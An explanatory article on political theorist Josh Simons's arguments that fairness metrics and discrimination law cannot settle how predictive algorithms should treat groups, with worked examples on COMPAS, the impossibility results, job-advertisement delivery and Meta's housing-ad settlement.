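# Josh Simons on Algorithmic Fairness, Discrimination Law and Their Limits

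## Who is Josh Simons, and what does he argue about fair algorithms?

Josh Simons (born 1993) is a British political theorist and former Labour MP who writes about how democracies should govern machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. Lenders, employers, courts, police forces and welfare agencies now use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a visit from a social worker. Over the past decade, researchers have asked how to make those decisions fair. Computer scientists have mostly looked for a statistical condition that a fair model would meet (a "fairness metric"), while lawyers have mostly asked how discrimination law, which legislators wrote with human decision-makers in mind, applies to software. Simons thinks neither approach will secure equality. He argues that the people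 who build a predictive system have to choose whose interests come first, that no formula can make that choice for them, and that in a democracy they must justify it to the public.

### Career

Simons took his first degree at Cambridge and worked for the Labour Party in Parliament and for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, before going to Harvard for a doctorate in government. Between 2018 and 2022 he was also a visiting research scientist at Facebook (now Meta), where his work included time on the Responsible AI team. He draws on this experience in his book, *Algorithms for the People* (2023). According to his profile at CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, he helped the company set up processes for building machine learning systems responsibly. In the same period he sat on an equality task force at the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body.

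He then went into politics, running the think tank Labour Together from 2022 to 2024, when he won the seat of Makerfield in north-west England. He became a junior minister in the Cabinet Office in September 2025 and took on the government's digital identity scheme in January 2026. He resigned both posts on 28 February 2026 after reports that Labour Together had commissioned an investigation of journalists while he ran it, though the independent adviser on ministerial standards had found no basis for saying he broke the Ministerial Code. In May he gave up his seat so that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, could stand for it.

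Simons does not run Burnham's policy unit, as the fact-checking charity Full Fact confirmed with him in September (*Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head*, 2026). Newspapers had tipped him for the job, and Facebook posts later announced that he had it. Journalists had reported that he was taking "a breather" after the birth of his son.

### The works

Simons develops his argument about fairness and discrimination in four works, which are better read as stages of one project than as separate studies. By 2019 he had formed the central idea, that machine learning is political and that its apparent impartiality hides this. The idea appears in New America's profile *Joshua Simons*, which accompanied his fellowship at that US think tank. He planned to use the fellowship to trace how models that allocate welfare and credit in India could disadvantage the scheduled castes,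 the groups at the bottom of the traditional caste order, without anyone intending it.

The first of the four is *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment*, a July 2021 conference paper he wrote with Sophia Adams Bhatti and Adrian Weller. It works through an imaginary discrimination suit against Facebook. They argue that when the outcome a model predicts is more common in one racial group than another, anyone who wants to use the model to advance racial justice will often have to take race into account deliberately. They then compare three policies: governments could continue to insist that models ignore race, let companies use race to reduce inequality in a few named areas, or require institutions to consider how to make outcomes more equal.

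Simons's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for the People* (2021), joins two debates that he thought had too little to do with each other, one about algorithmic fairness and discrimination and the other about how to regulate Facebook and Google. *A More Equal Future?* (2022) is a discussion paper for policymakers. Simons and Eli Frankel, then an undergraduate fellow at Harvard's ethics centre, adapted it from the manuscript of Simons's book. The paper replaces the imaginary lawsuit with a start-up that shows job advertisements to its users.

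Princeton University Press published the book in 2023, under the dissertation's title. After an opening chapter on the politics of machine learning, chapters 2 to 4, *Fairness*, *Discrimination* and *Political Equality*, explain in turn why statistical tests fall short, why the law does too, and what should guide institutions instead. The second half of the book turns to Facebook and Google. The diagnosis hardly changes across the four works, but the remedy becomes more specific. The 2021 paper offers a choice of three policies. Simons and Frankel argue for one of them, a legal duty to promote equality, and by 2023 Simons calls the statute that would impose it an AI Equality Act.

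He wrote much of this while working part-time with Facebook, one of the companies he was writing about. His profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, from his time as a doctoral student, mentions both the dissertation and the Facebook work. It is hard to say what difference this made. His proposals are not friendly to the company, since he wants the public to have a say in how it runs. But an advertising platform would welcome his claim that discrimination law stops well-meaning firms from repairing their own advertising systems. Readers should judge that claim on the legal argument for it, not on his inside knowledge.

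### How a prediction becomes a decision

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 old loans, showing what each borrower put on the application form and whether they repaid the loan. The bank's developers choose an outcome to predict, such as default within two years, and the pieces of information the model may use. A training algorithm then works through the old cases, adjusting the weight on each piece of information until the predictions fit what happened as closely as possible. The resulting model is a formula that uses a new applicant's details to calculate a number, such as a 12% chance of default.

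The formula contains only correlations. If the bank's staff used to offer people from certain districts worse terms, and those people defaulted more often as a result, the model will rate the next applicant from those districts as a bad risk. Sometimes the recorded outcome is itself a past human decision, such as whom a manager hired, and the model learns to predict what the manager would have done.

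When a model gives a loan applicant a 12% chance of default, someone at the bank must still decide where to set the cut-off, what happens to people on either side of it, and who may overrule the result. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an example from Simons's book that Boston Review (2024) also discusses in its review, shows how this works in practice. The tool helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. When a call comes in, a screener enters the details into the case system, and the tool returns a score. The system flags the case for mandatory investigation if the score is above one threshold, and the default is to take the case no further if it is below another. Staff can override the result, but the county records and reviews every override.

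People chose each of those settings rather than deriving them from the data. The developers had to pick a recorded event to stand for harm to a child. The county had to set the thresholds, and if it lowers the upper one, it will reach more children in danger but also send investigators to more families who have done nothing wrong. More data would improve the county's estimates of both numbers, but the county would still have to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable to rescue one child. The rule about overrides also matters, because screeners who must explain every departure from the score will probably depart from it less often. The American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats the designers' choices as policy decisions.

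### Why deleting race or sex does not work

Race and sex are protected characteristics, which means the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. Simons and many others think that removing these traits from the data does not keep them out of a decision. A version of the job-advertisement case from Simons and Frankel, with invented numbers, shows why.

A platform wants to show an advertisement for a permanent blue-collar job to the users most likely to click on it. It has 1,000 male and 1,000 female users. In the past, 10% of the men and 4% of the women have clicked on similar advertisements. These percentages are the groups' base rates, the share of each group for whom the outcome being predicted actually occurs. The developers delete sex from the data but keep a record of who follows parenting pages, which 800 of the women and 200 of the men do. Following these pages does not itself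 affect whether a user clicks.

The model will still find a proxy, a permitted piece of data that is correlated with a protected characteristic. Here the proxy for sex is whether a person follows parenting pages. Among the 1,000 followers, 32 women and 20 men clicked, a rate of 5.2%. Among the 1,000 others, 8 women and 80 men clicked, a rate of 8.8%. So the platform shows the advertisement to the people who do not follow parenting pages, who are 800 men and 200 women. A real platform holds hundreds of such pieces of data, and together they can predict sex far better than this one does.

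The disparity may then grow. Women made 40 of the 140 clicks in the old data, but if they keep clicking at the same rate, they will make only 8 of the 88 new ones. A system that keeps learning from its own results has less and less evidence of women who want the job. Simons and Frankel call this a feedback loop, and they point out that the platform passed on a difference between men and women that it did not create.

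The developers could try to delete the proxies too, but the model's inputs are only part of the problem. Men and women click at different rates in this example, so a model that predicted clicks perfectly would still show the advertisement mostly to men. Simons and Frankel make the general point that the outcomes institutions want to predict are often themselves correlated with protected characteristics. If the developers remove everything that correlates with sex, they will narrow the gap, but they may lose much of what made the prediction useful.

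The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that a decision system could commit here. If the platform had used sex itself to decide who saw the advertisement, that would be disparate treatment (roughly, direct discrimination in UK law), the US term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. With sex deleted, a woman who never saw the advertisement would have to complain of disparate impact (roughly, indirect discrimination in UK law), meaning that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification. In a judgment that Simons and Frankel quote, the UK Supreme Court explained that the rule against direct discrimination aims at formal equality of treatment, while the rule against indirect discrimination aims at something closer to equality of results. The court held that the same act cannot be both direct and indirect discrimination.

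### The claim that machine learning is political

Simons argues that whoever designs a predictive system decides what to predict, from which data, with which variables and with what cut-off, and that different choices benefit different groups. The job platform can maximise clicks, or it can accept fewer clicks so that more women hear about better-paid work. Simons and Frankel argue that in some cases, and perhaps all, there is no neutral setting, because a company that leaves the model alone has in effect accepted the pattern in its data. If so, designers, like legislators, are weighing some citizens' interests against others', and they should have to give their reasons in public, where citizens can dispute them. Simons calls machine learning political in this sense, without accusing engineers of party bias.

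Simons and Frankel start from Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that technologies in general have politics. They argue that a system can be perfectly consistent and still reproduce the inequality it started from. This challenges the promise that software will make institutions fairer by treating everyone consistently, without the tiredness or prejudice of a human official.

The thesis as it stands doesn't explain which choices need a public justification. Many choices, such as a cinema's decision to show only horror films, favour some people over others without needing one. Simons tries to distinguish a mortgage lender from a cinema by how much each affects people's ability to take part in public life as equals, which he calls political equality. Much of his argument therefore depends on whether political equality can support this distinction.

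Simons also claims in the book that machine learning raises the stakes, because one model can quickly shape the lives of millions of people. The book's reviewer in Boston Review admires it but is not persuaded on this point, arguing that decisions about taking children from their parents were just as grave when caseworkers made them unaided, and that the families affected were disproportionately poor and non-white then too. The reviewer also objects to a thought experiment in which the Allegheny tool displaces an empathetic caseworker who knows the history of racism in American welfare, because real caseworkers have bad days and prejudices. The reviewer cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who describes the child welfare system as a form of terror visited on poor families. If Simons had imagined a prejudiced caseworker in such a system, he might have seen some benefit in the tool.

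The reviewer seems right about the caseworker, though Simons has a slightly stronger case on the stakes than the review allows. A badly placed threshold applies to every call the county receives, whereas the errors of fifty caseworkers will at least partly differ from one another. But a threshold is also written down, so outsiders can find it and argue about it, which they can seldom do with a caseworker's hunch. Simons says something close to this elsewhere in the book. He thinks that having to specify a model forces institutions to state openly the goals and priorities they had left vague, and he counts this as an opportunity for democracy. Given the reviewer's objection, Simons has to give up the suggestion that algorithms are a special danger, but his main claim then applies more widely. If the county scrapped the tool and relied on its caseworkers again, that would also be a political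 choice and would need the same kind of public defence.

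## Why does he think statistical tests cannot settle what is fair?

If designers have to choose whose interests come first, a test of whether they chose well would help. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of fairness metrics for this purpose. But when base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies one of the three most relevant metrics will usually fail another. This conflict makes Simons's view that fairness is a matter for political argument much more plausible, though it proves less than it first appears to.

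### Three fairness metrics

Suppose a court uses a tool to predict which defendants police will arrest again within two years. The tool flags some of them as high risk, and judges tend to keep those people in jail until trial. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each. The numbers in the table are invented, and "harmless" is shorthand for people whom police do not arrest again.

| | Group A | Group B |
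|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged and arrested again | 350 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Share of future arrests caught | 70% | 70% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 30% (150 of 500) | 7.5% (60 of 800) |

A tool has equal selection rates if it flags the same share of every group. This one fails because it flags half of A and a fifth of B. A tool has equal error rates if each kind of mistake is equally common in every group. This one misses 30% of future arrests in both groups, but it wrongly flags 30% of the people in A who are not later arrested and only 7.5% of those in B. A tool has equal predictive value if a flag, or a given score, indicates the same likelihood of arrest in every group. This one passes because 70% of its flags are right in both.

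All three metrics have some appeal. A harmless defendant in group A has good reason to care about error rates, since she is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless defendant in group B. Predictive value matters to a judge because, if a flag meant an 80% chance of arrest in one group and a 50% chance in the other, she could not interpret it without knowing the defendant's group. Equal selection rates appeal mainly to people who think the gap in arrests is itself a product of injustice, which the court should not pass on. But this metric can also hurt the people it seems to favour. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a prison system that applies it to men and women. If men reoffend more often, equalising the rates could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk.

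### The COMPAS dispute

These metrics became famous through an argument about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for the criminal courts made by the American company Northpointe (later Equivant). In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from a Florida jurisdiction with later arrests. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* reports their main finding, that among defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years, 45% of the black defendants had received high risk scores, against 24% of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was racially biased. Northpointe replied that within each risk category, black and white defendants had the same rearrest rate.

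ProPublica measured error rates, Northpointe measured predictive value, and both had their facts right. Black defendants in the Florida data had a higher base rate, as group A does in the example. Academics went on to argue about whether unequal error rates matter at all, but the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that this debate hardly affected public opinion. Most people found ProPublica's numbers troubling without needing a theory.

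### Why the metrics conflict

The gap in wrongful flags follows from the base rates. If 70% of flags are right, every seven correct flags come with three wrong ones. So if the tool correctly flags 350 people in A and 140 in B, it also wrongly flags 150 in A and 60 in B. Those 150 are 30% of the 500 harmless people in A, while the 60 are only 7.5% of the 800 in B.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed this relationship as a formula in 2017. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flags that are right, and TPR the share of future arrests that the tool catches. The share of harmless people it flags is then:

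p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this comes to 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 30%, and for group B to 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 7.5%. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p), the odds of arrest, can differ. Those odds are four times as high in A, so the rate of wrongful flags must be too. A better tool would shrink both rates without changing their ratio. If 95% of its flags were right and it caught 95% of future arrests, it would flag 5% of A's harmless members and 1.25% of B's.

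Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in 2016 for tools that give each person a score, such as a 30% chance of arrest. They set three conditions. The scores should be accurate within each group, so that police do arrest 30% of the people who score 30%. People whom police will not arrest should have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people whom police will arrest should have the same average score, y, in both groups. If the scores are accurate, a group's average score equals its base rate p, the share of its members whom police will arrest, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this equation with the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Unless the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, a designer has to give up at least one of the three conditions.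 Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

The court can still insist on equal error rates, but then flags will be less reliable in one group than in the other. Suppose a redesigned tool flags 70% of the people who will be arrested again and 15% of harmless people in each group. A flag is now right 82% of the time in A and 54% of the time in B, so judges who treat all flags alike will be jailing people in B on much weaker evidence. Equal selection rates would also force mistakes. If the tool flagged 350 people in each group, even with perfect information it would have to flag 150 harmless people in B and let 150 people in A go whom police will arrest again.

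### Simons's own case

Simons's 2021 paper, *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment*, cites both proofs, but his explanation of why fairness is contested starts with Aristotle. Simons and Frankel take from Aristotle the principle that one should treat like cases alike and unlike cases in proportion to their unlikeness. They add an Aesop fable in which a fox serves itself and a crane the same soup in the same kind of shallow dish, and the crane can't eat because of its long beak. The principle leaves open which differences matter. Simons and Frankel hold that in a democracy this question has no settled right answer and that citizens have to keep arguing about it.

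This helps explain why the metrics conflict, since each one treats a different set of people as alike. Someone who wants equal error rates compares people by what they will do, so two harmless defendants should be equally likely to be flagged. Someone who wants equal predictive value compares people by what the court knows about them now. Someone who wants equal selection rates compares whole groups, whatever their members have done or will do. The formulas define each comparison precisely, but a court can't use them to decide which comparison to make.

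In the book's chapter on fairness, Simons uses the phrase "about society, not mathematics". *Review of Josh Simons’ Book “Algorithms for the People”* (Klikauer, 2025) quotes it along with a remark on the history of racism in American criminal justice. According to Boston Review, Simons also worries that when engineers have to put moral questions in numbers, the results acquire a "veil of scientific authority" that hides the moral and political judgments involved in generating the data.

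He has a good point about the data, as the example can show. Suppose that 500 people in each group commit a new offence, and that police arrest all 500 in A but only 200 in B, because they patrol B's neighbourhoods less. Every number in the table stays the same, so the tool still has equal predictive value and unequal error rates, but 300 of the "harmless" people in B are offenders whom nobody caught. Anyone who calculates a fairness metric from arrest records assumes that those records correctly show who is dangerous.

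### Other critics of the metrics

Several fairness researchers have reached similar conclusions, so Simons is less unusual than he may seem to readers who know only the computer science. He disagrees with these researchers mostly about what should replace the metrics.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that researchers feel trapped by the impossibility result only because they look at one decision at a time. He proposes moving from formal to "substantive" fairness. Reformers would ask what social hierarchy produced the difference in base rates, and whether the institution could attach less harmful consequences to a high score. If a flag led to a text message about the next hearing instead of jail, the 150 harmless people in group A would lose almost nothing. Simons shares Green's focus on hierarchy, but he is less inclined to think, as Green does, that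 this approach escapes the dilemma. For Simons, it would still be a political choice how much to spend on text messages and which defendants to jail anyway.

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of information ethics whom the 2021 paper cites, made a more radical criticism in 2019, arguing that fairness research had inherited the weaknesses of American antidiscrimination thinking. Such research tends to look for individual culprits, consider one trait at a time, and concentrate on a few goods such as jobs and loans. A tool could have equal error rates for black and white people, and for men and women, and still make far more mistakes about black women. Hoffmann also asks how a system produces advantage for some, which researchers rarely do when measuring harm to others. Simons agrees with much of this, but he has more faith in legislation and hopes that a better equality statute can do what the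 present law cannot.

Economists tend to put the problem in terms of welfare. In *Fairness and machine learning*, a lecture for students at Oxford, Maximilian Kasy (2022) identifies three limitations of the leading definitions, drawing on a paper he wrote with Rediet Abebe the year before. Under these definitions, an inequality is acceptable if merit appears to justify it, even if the merit comes from an expensive education. The definitions also cover only how one algorithm treats people, leaving out the inequality around it, and they compare groups, so they miss inequality within a group. Kasy would ask how an algorithm changes people's welfare and then decide how much weight to give each person's gains and losses. Like Simons, he thinks it matters who controls the algorithm's objective. But a welfare calculation can treat a loss of standing as one harm among others, whereas Simons gives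 priority to whether citizens can deal with one another as equals. The philosopher Youjin Kong (2025) combines the two concerns in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, adding equality in social relations to equality in the distribution of goods.

Narayanan is the critic closest to Simons, and also the one who poses the most difficulty for him. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness a category error because fairness is a property of the whole institution, not of one component's statistics. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he argues, readers could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative ideas of fairness, which concern how one person or group fares relative to another, from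 non-comparative ones. All three metrics are comparative, so a court could satisfy them by treating everyone equally badly.

He also uses hiring software as an example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When investigators added a bookshelf behind the candidate in a video, one tool gave a much higher score. Employers use such products mostly on applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres. No metric would reveal this pattern, because each metric covers only one system at a time.

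Narayanan agrees with Simons that values should be chosen through democratic politics. In 2016 reporters found that in one set of cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan says researchers could write a fairness metric to justify almost any level of disparity, but the public should decide how far Amazon should make up for the country's history.

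Simons sees an opportunity for openness when institutions have to specify their goals, but Narayanan is much less hopeful. Drawing on Charles Lindblom's 1959 essay on how administrators "muddle through", he replies that officials usually discover what they value by comparing actual policies, and can't state it in advance. If a model requires them to state a goal, the most persistent party may end up setting it, or the engineers may choose whatever is convenient. His example is organ transplants, where algorithms have pushed allocation towards maximising benefit and away from other moral considerations, apparently without much public awareness. This is a difficulty for Simons, because a precise goal did not produce a public argument, though Simons could fairly answer that this shows why institutions need a process for having one. Their priorities also differ. Narayanan worries most about explanations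 and appeals for individuals, and less about the audits and impact assessments that institutions carry out while designing a system.

### The defence of formal work

The metrics are still useful. ProPublica found the problem with COMPAS by comparing error rates. Narayanan, who has left the field, credits the field with several repairs: Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas, and Facebook adjusted how it delivers some advertisements. He thinks companies would not have acted without public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits, but that scrutiny depended on measurements. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, denies that any single test of fairness exists and treats the various criteria as ways to diagnose possible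 discrimination. Such tests are worth running even though passing one does not guarantee that a system is fair.

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defend technical work more broadly in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. They accept that much of it treats an unjust status quo as fixed, but think computer scientists can still help by measuring problems, making policymakers spell out what they want, and proving what technology cannot do. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who also worked on the paper, had already proved one such limit with the impossibility result. Simons's own argument relies on this kind of work, so he could hardly object to it.

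Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel criticise the metrics for a different reason. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they argue that error rates are a poor guide to discrimination because they depend on how risk is spread within each group, and so can differ even if a court applies one standard to everybody. They also think equal predictive value is too weak. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and repayment histories. Its scores might be accurate on average in every group, but it would still turn away reliable borrowers who live in poor districts.

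Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as well as possible and then apply a threshold that reflects the costs and benefits of the decision. In a later version of their paper, published with other colleagues in 2023, they used a model of university admissions to show that imposing popular fairness conditions could produce a class that was both less diverse and less well prepared than the university could have had by aiming at those outcomes directly. Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and colleagues likewise warn in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) that such constraints can hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

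These statisticians and Simons both want institutions to look at consequences, and both think a formula can distract from them. They disagree about what is left to decide. Someone using the statisticians' method still has to judge how bad a needless month in jail is compared with a burglary, and whether diversity is worth some loss of preparation. Simons thinks most of the politics lies in these judgments.

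### How much the impossibility result proves

The result means that a designer can't avoid the moral argument by satisfying every plausible metric. How much that matters in practice depends on the numbers. With base rates of 30% and 25% instead of 50% and 20%, and a tool otherwise like the one in the table, the rates of wrongful flags would be 12.9% and 10%. Many people could accept that difference. Andrew Bell and colleagues reported in 2023 that, given a small margin of error, there are often many models that nearly satisfy the supposedly incompatible conditions at once. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani had found in 2021, across several public policy projects, that they could make a tool equally good at finding people in different groups with almost no loss of accuracy. These findings weaken the claim that designers always face a painful choice, but somebody still has to decide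 what margin is small enough, and in cases like COMPAS the gap was large.

A more serious problem is that having a choice of metrics doesn't show that they are all equally defensible. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of them are not requirements of fairness. A version of his example, with simplified numbers, has people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In one room half the coins say 90% and half say 10%; in the other, half say 60% and half say 40%. A predictor calls heads whenever the label is above 50%. It will wrongly call heads for about 10% of the people whose coins land tails in the first room, and about 40% in the second. Yet it has applied the same rule to everyone, with perfect information about their coins, and it is hard to see whom it has wronged. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves,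 and that of the standard criteria only accurate scores within each group could be a requirement of fairness. If he is right, the conflict between the metrics poses no dilemma, because fairness requires at most one of them.

Simons has a reply to this, though it doesn't depend on the impossibility result. A coin's bias is a physical fact about the coin, but a defendant's chance of arrest depends partly on where the police patrol and on who has had access to work and housing. A court may have reasons not to pass those differences on, and whether it should would remain a question even if the mathematical conflict disappeared. A tool that predicted every arrest correctly would have equal error rates, because it would make no errors, and equal predictive value, because every flag would be right. It would still flag half of group A and a fifth of group B, much as perfect predictions of clicks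 would leave the job platform's disparity in place. The real choice is whether to accept the base rates or try to change what follows from them, and Simons's argument is stronger if it starts from that choice.

But showing that someone must make a value judgment does not show that the public must make it. Governments leave many value judgments to experts, such as how much risk a new medicine may carry. Evidence can also narrow a moral disagreement. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The respondents thought even short spells in jail were so bad that, by the researchers' estimate, no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. A court that accepted this would stop jailing people based on risk scores, so it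 would have little need to choose between error rates and predictive value. But the respondents were making a value judgment too, and a legislature could reject it. Simons needs his theory of political equality to show that citizens should make the final decision, because no proof about error rates can show that.

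## Why does he think discrimination law falls short?

Suppose the job platform does not want to pass on the difference between men's and women's clicks. Simons thinks American discrimination law would give it little reason to act and might forbid the best fix. He traces this to two principles behind the law, which conflict more openly when institutions use predictions to make decisions.

### Two ideas of what the law is for

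Anti-classification is the principle that decisions should not use protected characteristics at all. Simons and Frankel explain that, under this principle, a person's race or sex is morally irrelevant to whether she gets a mortgage, a job or bail. Anti-subordination is the principle that decisions should not keep some social groups under the power of others. On this view, the law protects women because institutions have long shut them out of important opportunities, whether or not anyone now intends to exclude them.

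Simons and Frankel compare the principles in three kinds of cases, which roughly follow the history of discrimination law. A shop sign banning black customers violates both principles, because it uses race and keeps black people out of public life.

A literacy or education requirement for a job is a harder case. A supporter of anti-classification will ask whether the employer is using the requirement as a disguise for race, while a supporter of anti-subordination will ask how it affects the balance of power between groups. They may reach different answers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. Black applicants did worse, largely because they had attended segregated schools. The Court did not find that the company intended to exclude Black applicants, but it struck down the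 requirements because the company had not shown that they were related to the work.

In the job-advertisement case, the principles conflict. Women on Simons and Frankel's imaginary platform click more on advertisements for short-term service and office jobs, while men click more on advertisements for better-paid, longer-term blue-collar jobs. The model shows each sex more of the advertisements it tends to click on, and the new clicks feed back into the model. The owner wants to narrow the gap, partly on principle and partly to win customers, and a computer scientist finds that the best way is to include gender in the training data and the model. The owner's lawyers reject this because the platform would be deliberately using gender to decide who sees which advertisement.

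Courts have faced this conflict for decades in affirmative action cases, but Simons and Frankel think machine learning makes it harder to avoid. Nobody could observe what part gender played in a manager's decision, so courts never had to work out exactly what it means to decide because of gender. The developer of a model, however, has to choose whether to include gender as a variable.

The hypothetical suit against Facebook in *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* raises the same conflict over race. If courts interpret equal treatment as ignoring race, they will permit a model that compounds existing disadvantage and restrict what the company can do about it. Such a suit was plausible, since the US housing department had charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, a charge the paper cites.

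### What the repair involves

Adding gender to a model doesn't by itself narrow a gap, a point Simons and Frankel don't discuss. In the earlier example, 10% of men and 4% of women click, whether or not they follow parenting pages, and the platform can show the advertisement to only 1,000 of its 2,000 users.

| How the platform uses sex | Men shown the advertisement | Women shown it | Expected clicks |
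|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 800 | 200 | 88 |
| To predict each user's clicks | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| To reserve half the places for women | 500 | 500 | 70 |
| In training only | about 500 | about 500 | about 70 |

If the developers add sex and still have the model maximise clicks, no woman will see the advertisement. They could reserve places for women, the option the lawyers would most clearly reject. Or they could adapt Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie's 2020 method for removing the influence of race. They would train the model with sex included, so that parenting pages no longer help it predict clicks, and then score every user as if he or she were of average sex. Everybody would score 7%, so the platform would pick at random, and about half the people it picked would be women. Reserving places gives the same result here, but a reserved place goes to a woman because she is a woman, whereas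 under the training method no user's own sex affects what that user sees. Whether a court would accept this distinction is one of the main open questions in the field.

### Why an accurate model can survive a lawsuit

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to employment, has three steps. If the statute covers the platform, a woman who did not see the advertisement could bring such a claim over the model that ignores sex.

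She must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The platform showed the advertisement to 20% of women and 80% of men, so the women's rate is a quarter of the men's. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign.

The platform must then justify the practice as a business necessity. It will reply that it sells clicks, and that its model delivers 88 clicks while a random choice would deliver 70.

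She can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the platform refused to adopt. But courts have generally expected the alternative to serve the business about as well, and choosing at random loses a fifth of the clicks. Reserving places for women loses as many and is probably also disparate treatment. Her challenge fails because the model correctly predicts behaviour that is itself unequal.

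A claimant has more room to argue than this suggests, because she can challenge the choice to predict clicks. An employer must justify its methods by the needs of the job, and a click shows interest in an advertisement, not ability to do the work. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can often find several models of nearly equal accuracy with quite different disparities, and that companies should have a duty to look for them. Such a duty would not help the woman in this example, where every more equal option gets fewer clicks, but it could help against a company that stopped at the first model that worked.

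### Facebook's advertisements

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether Facebook's system behaved this way. They bought advertisements for eleven kinds of job, asked Facebook to show them to the same target audience, and recorded who saw them. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female, and taxi jobs to one that was 75% black. The researchers also ran advertisements with images so transparent that software could detect them but people could not. Facebook still showed these advertisements to skewed audiences, so its software must have been predicting who would be interested from the image itself.

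In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann compared ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but whose current workforces differ by sex, such as driving for Domino's and delivering for Instacart. Facebook still skewed delivery towards the sex that already dominated each workforce, and LinkedIn did not. Qualifications cannot explain this gap, so the finding would help a claimant at the justification step, where a defender of Facebook could argue that most lumber workers are men anyway. Sapiezynski and others also tested Special Ad Audiences, a tool Facebook built to find users similar to an advertiser's customers without considering traits such as sex. Its audiences were nearly as skewed as those of the ordinary tool, which supports Simons's view that blindness to such traits does not work.

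In June 2022, two months after Simons and Frankel's paper appeared, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and settled the case. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. According to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*, this system compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of most housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity.

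So government lawyers negotiated the kind of repair that the imaginary lawyers refuse. This is the best evidence that Simons and Frankel overstate what the law forbids. But a settlement is an agreement between two parties, and no court had to decide whether a user who lost out because of the system could successfully sue over it.

Imana and colleagues found in 2025 that the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same money. The terms also let Meta narrow a gap by showing an advertisement less to everyone. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, after which the settlement would no longer require Meta to keep the system running.

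### Those who think existing law can cope

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that software should make discrimination easier to prove. Managers lie about their reasons or don't know them. An investigator with access to an algorithm can change one detail of an application and see whether the score moves, inspect the training data, and find out which outcome the developers told it to predict. She can then work out how much of a disparity comes from those choices and how much from pre-existing differences between groups. This depends on rules that make companies keep their data and records. Kleinberg and his co-authors warn that without such rules, detection could become even harder than it is now.

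Kleinberg and colleagues are probably right about detection, but Simons is mainly worried about what comes after it. Once the investigator has traced the platform's gap to a real difference in clicks, the law may offer no further remedy. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that American law does not pursue representation as such, and that race-conscious attempts to achieve it raise serious legal problems. They give a better reason than Simons and Frankel for letting a model use race. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black pupils, only a model given applicants' race can learn that those pupils do better at college than their letters suggest. Correcting for this makes the predictions more accurate and requires no sacrifice from the institution.

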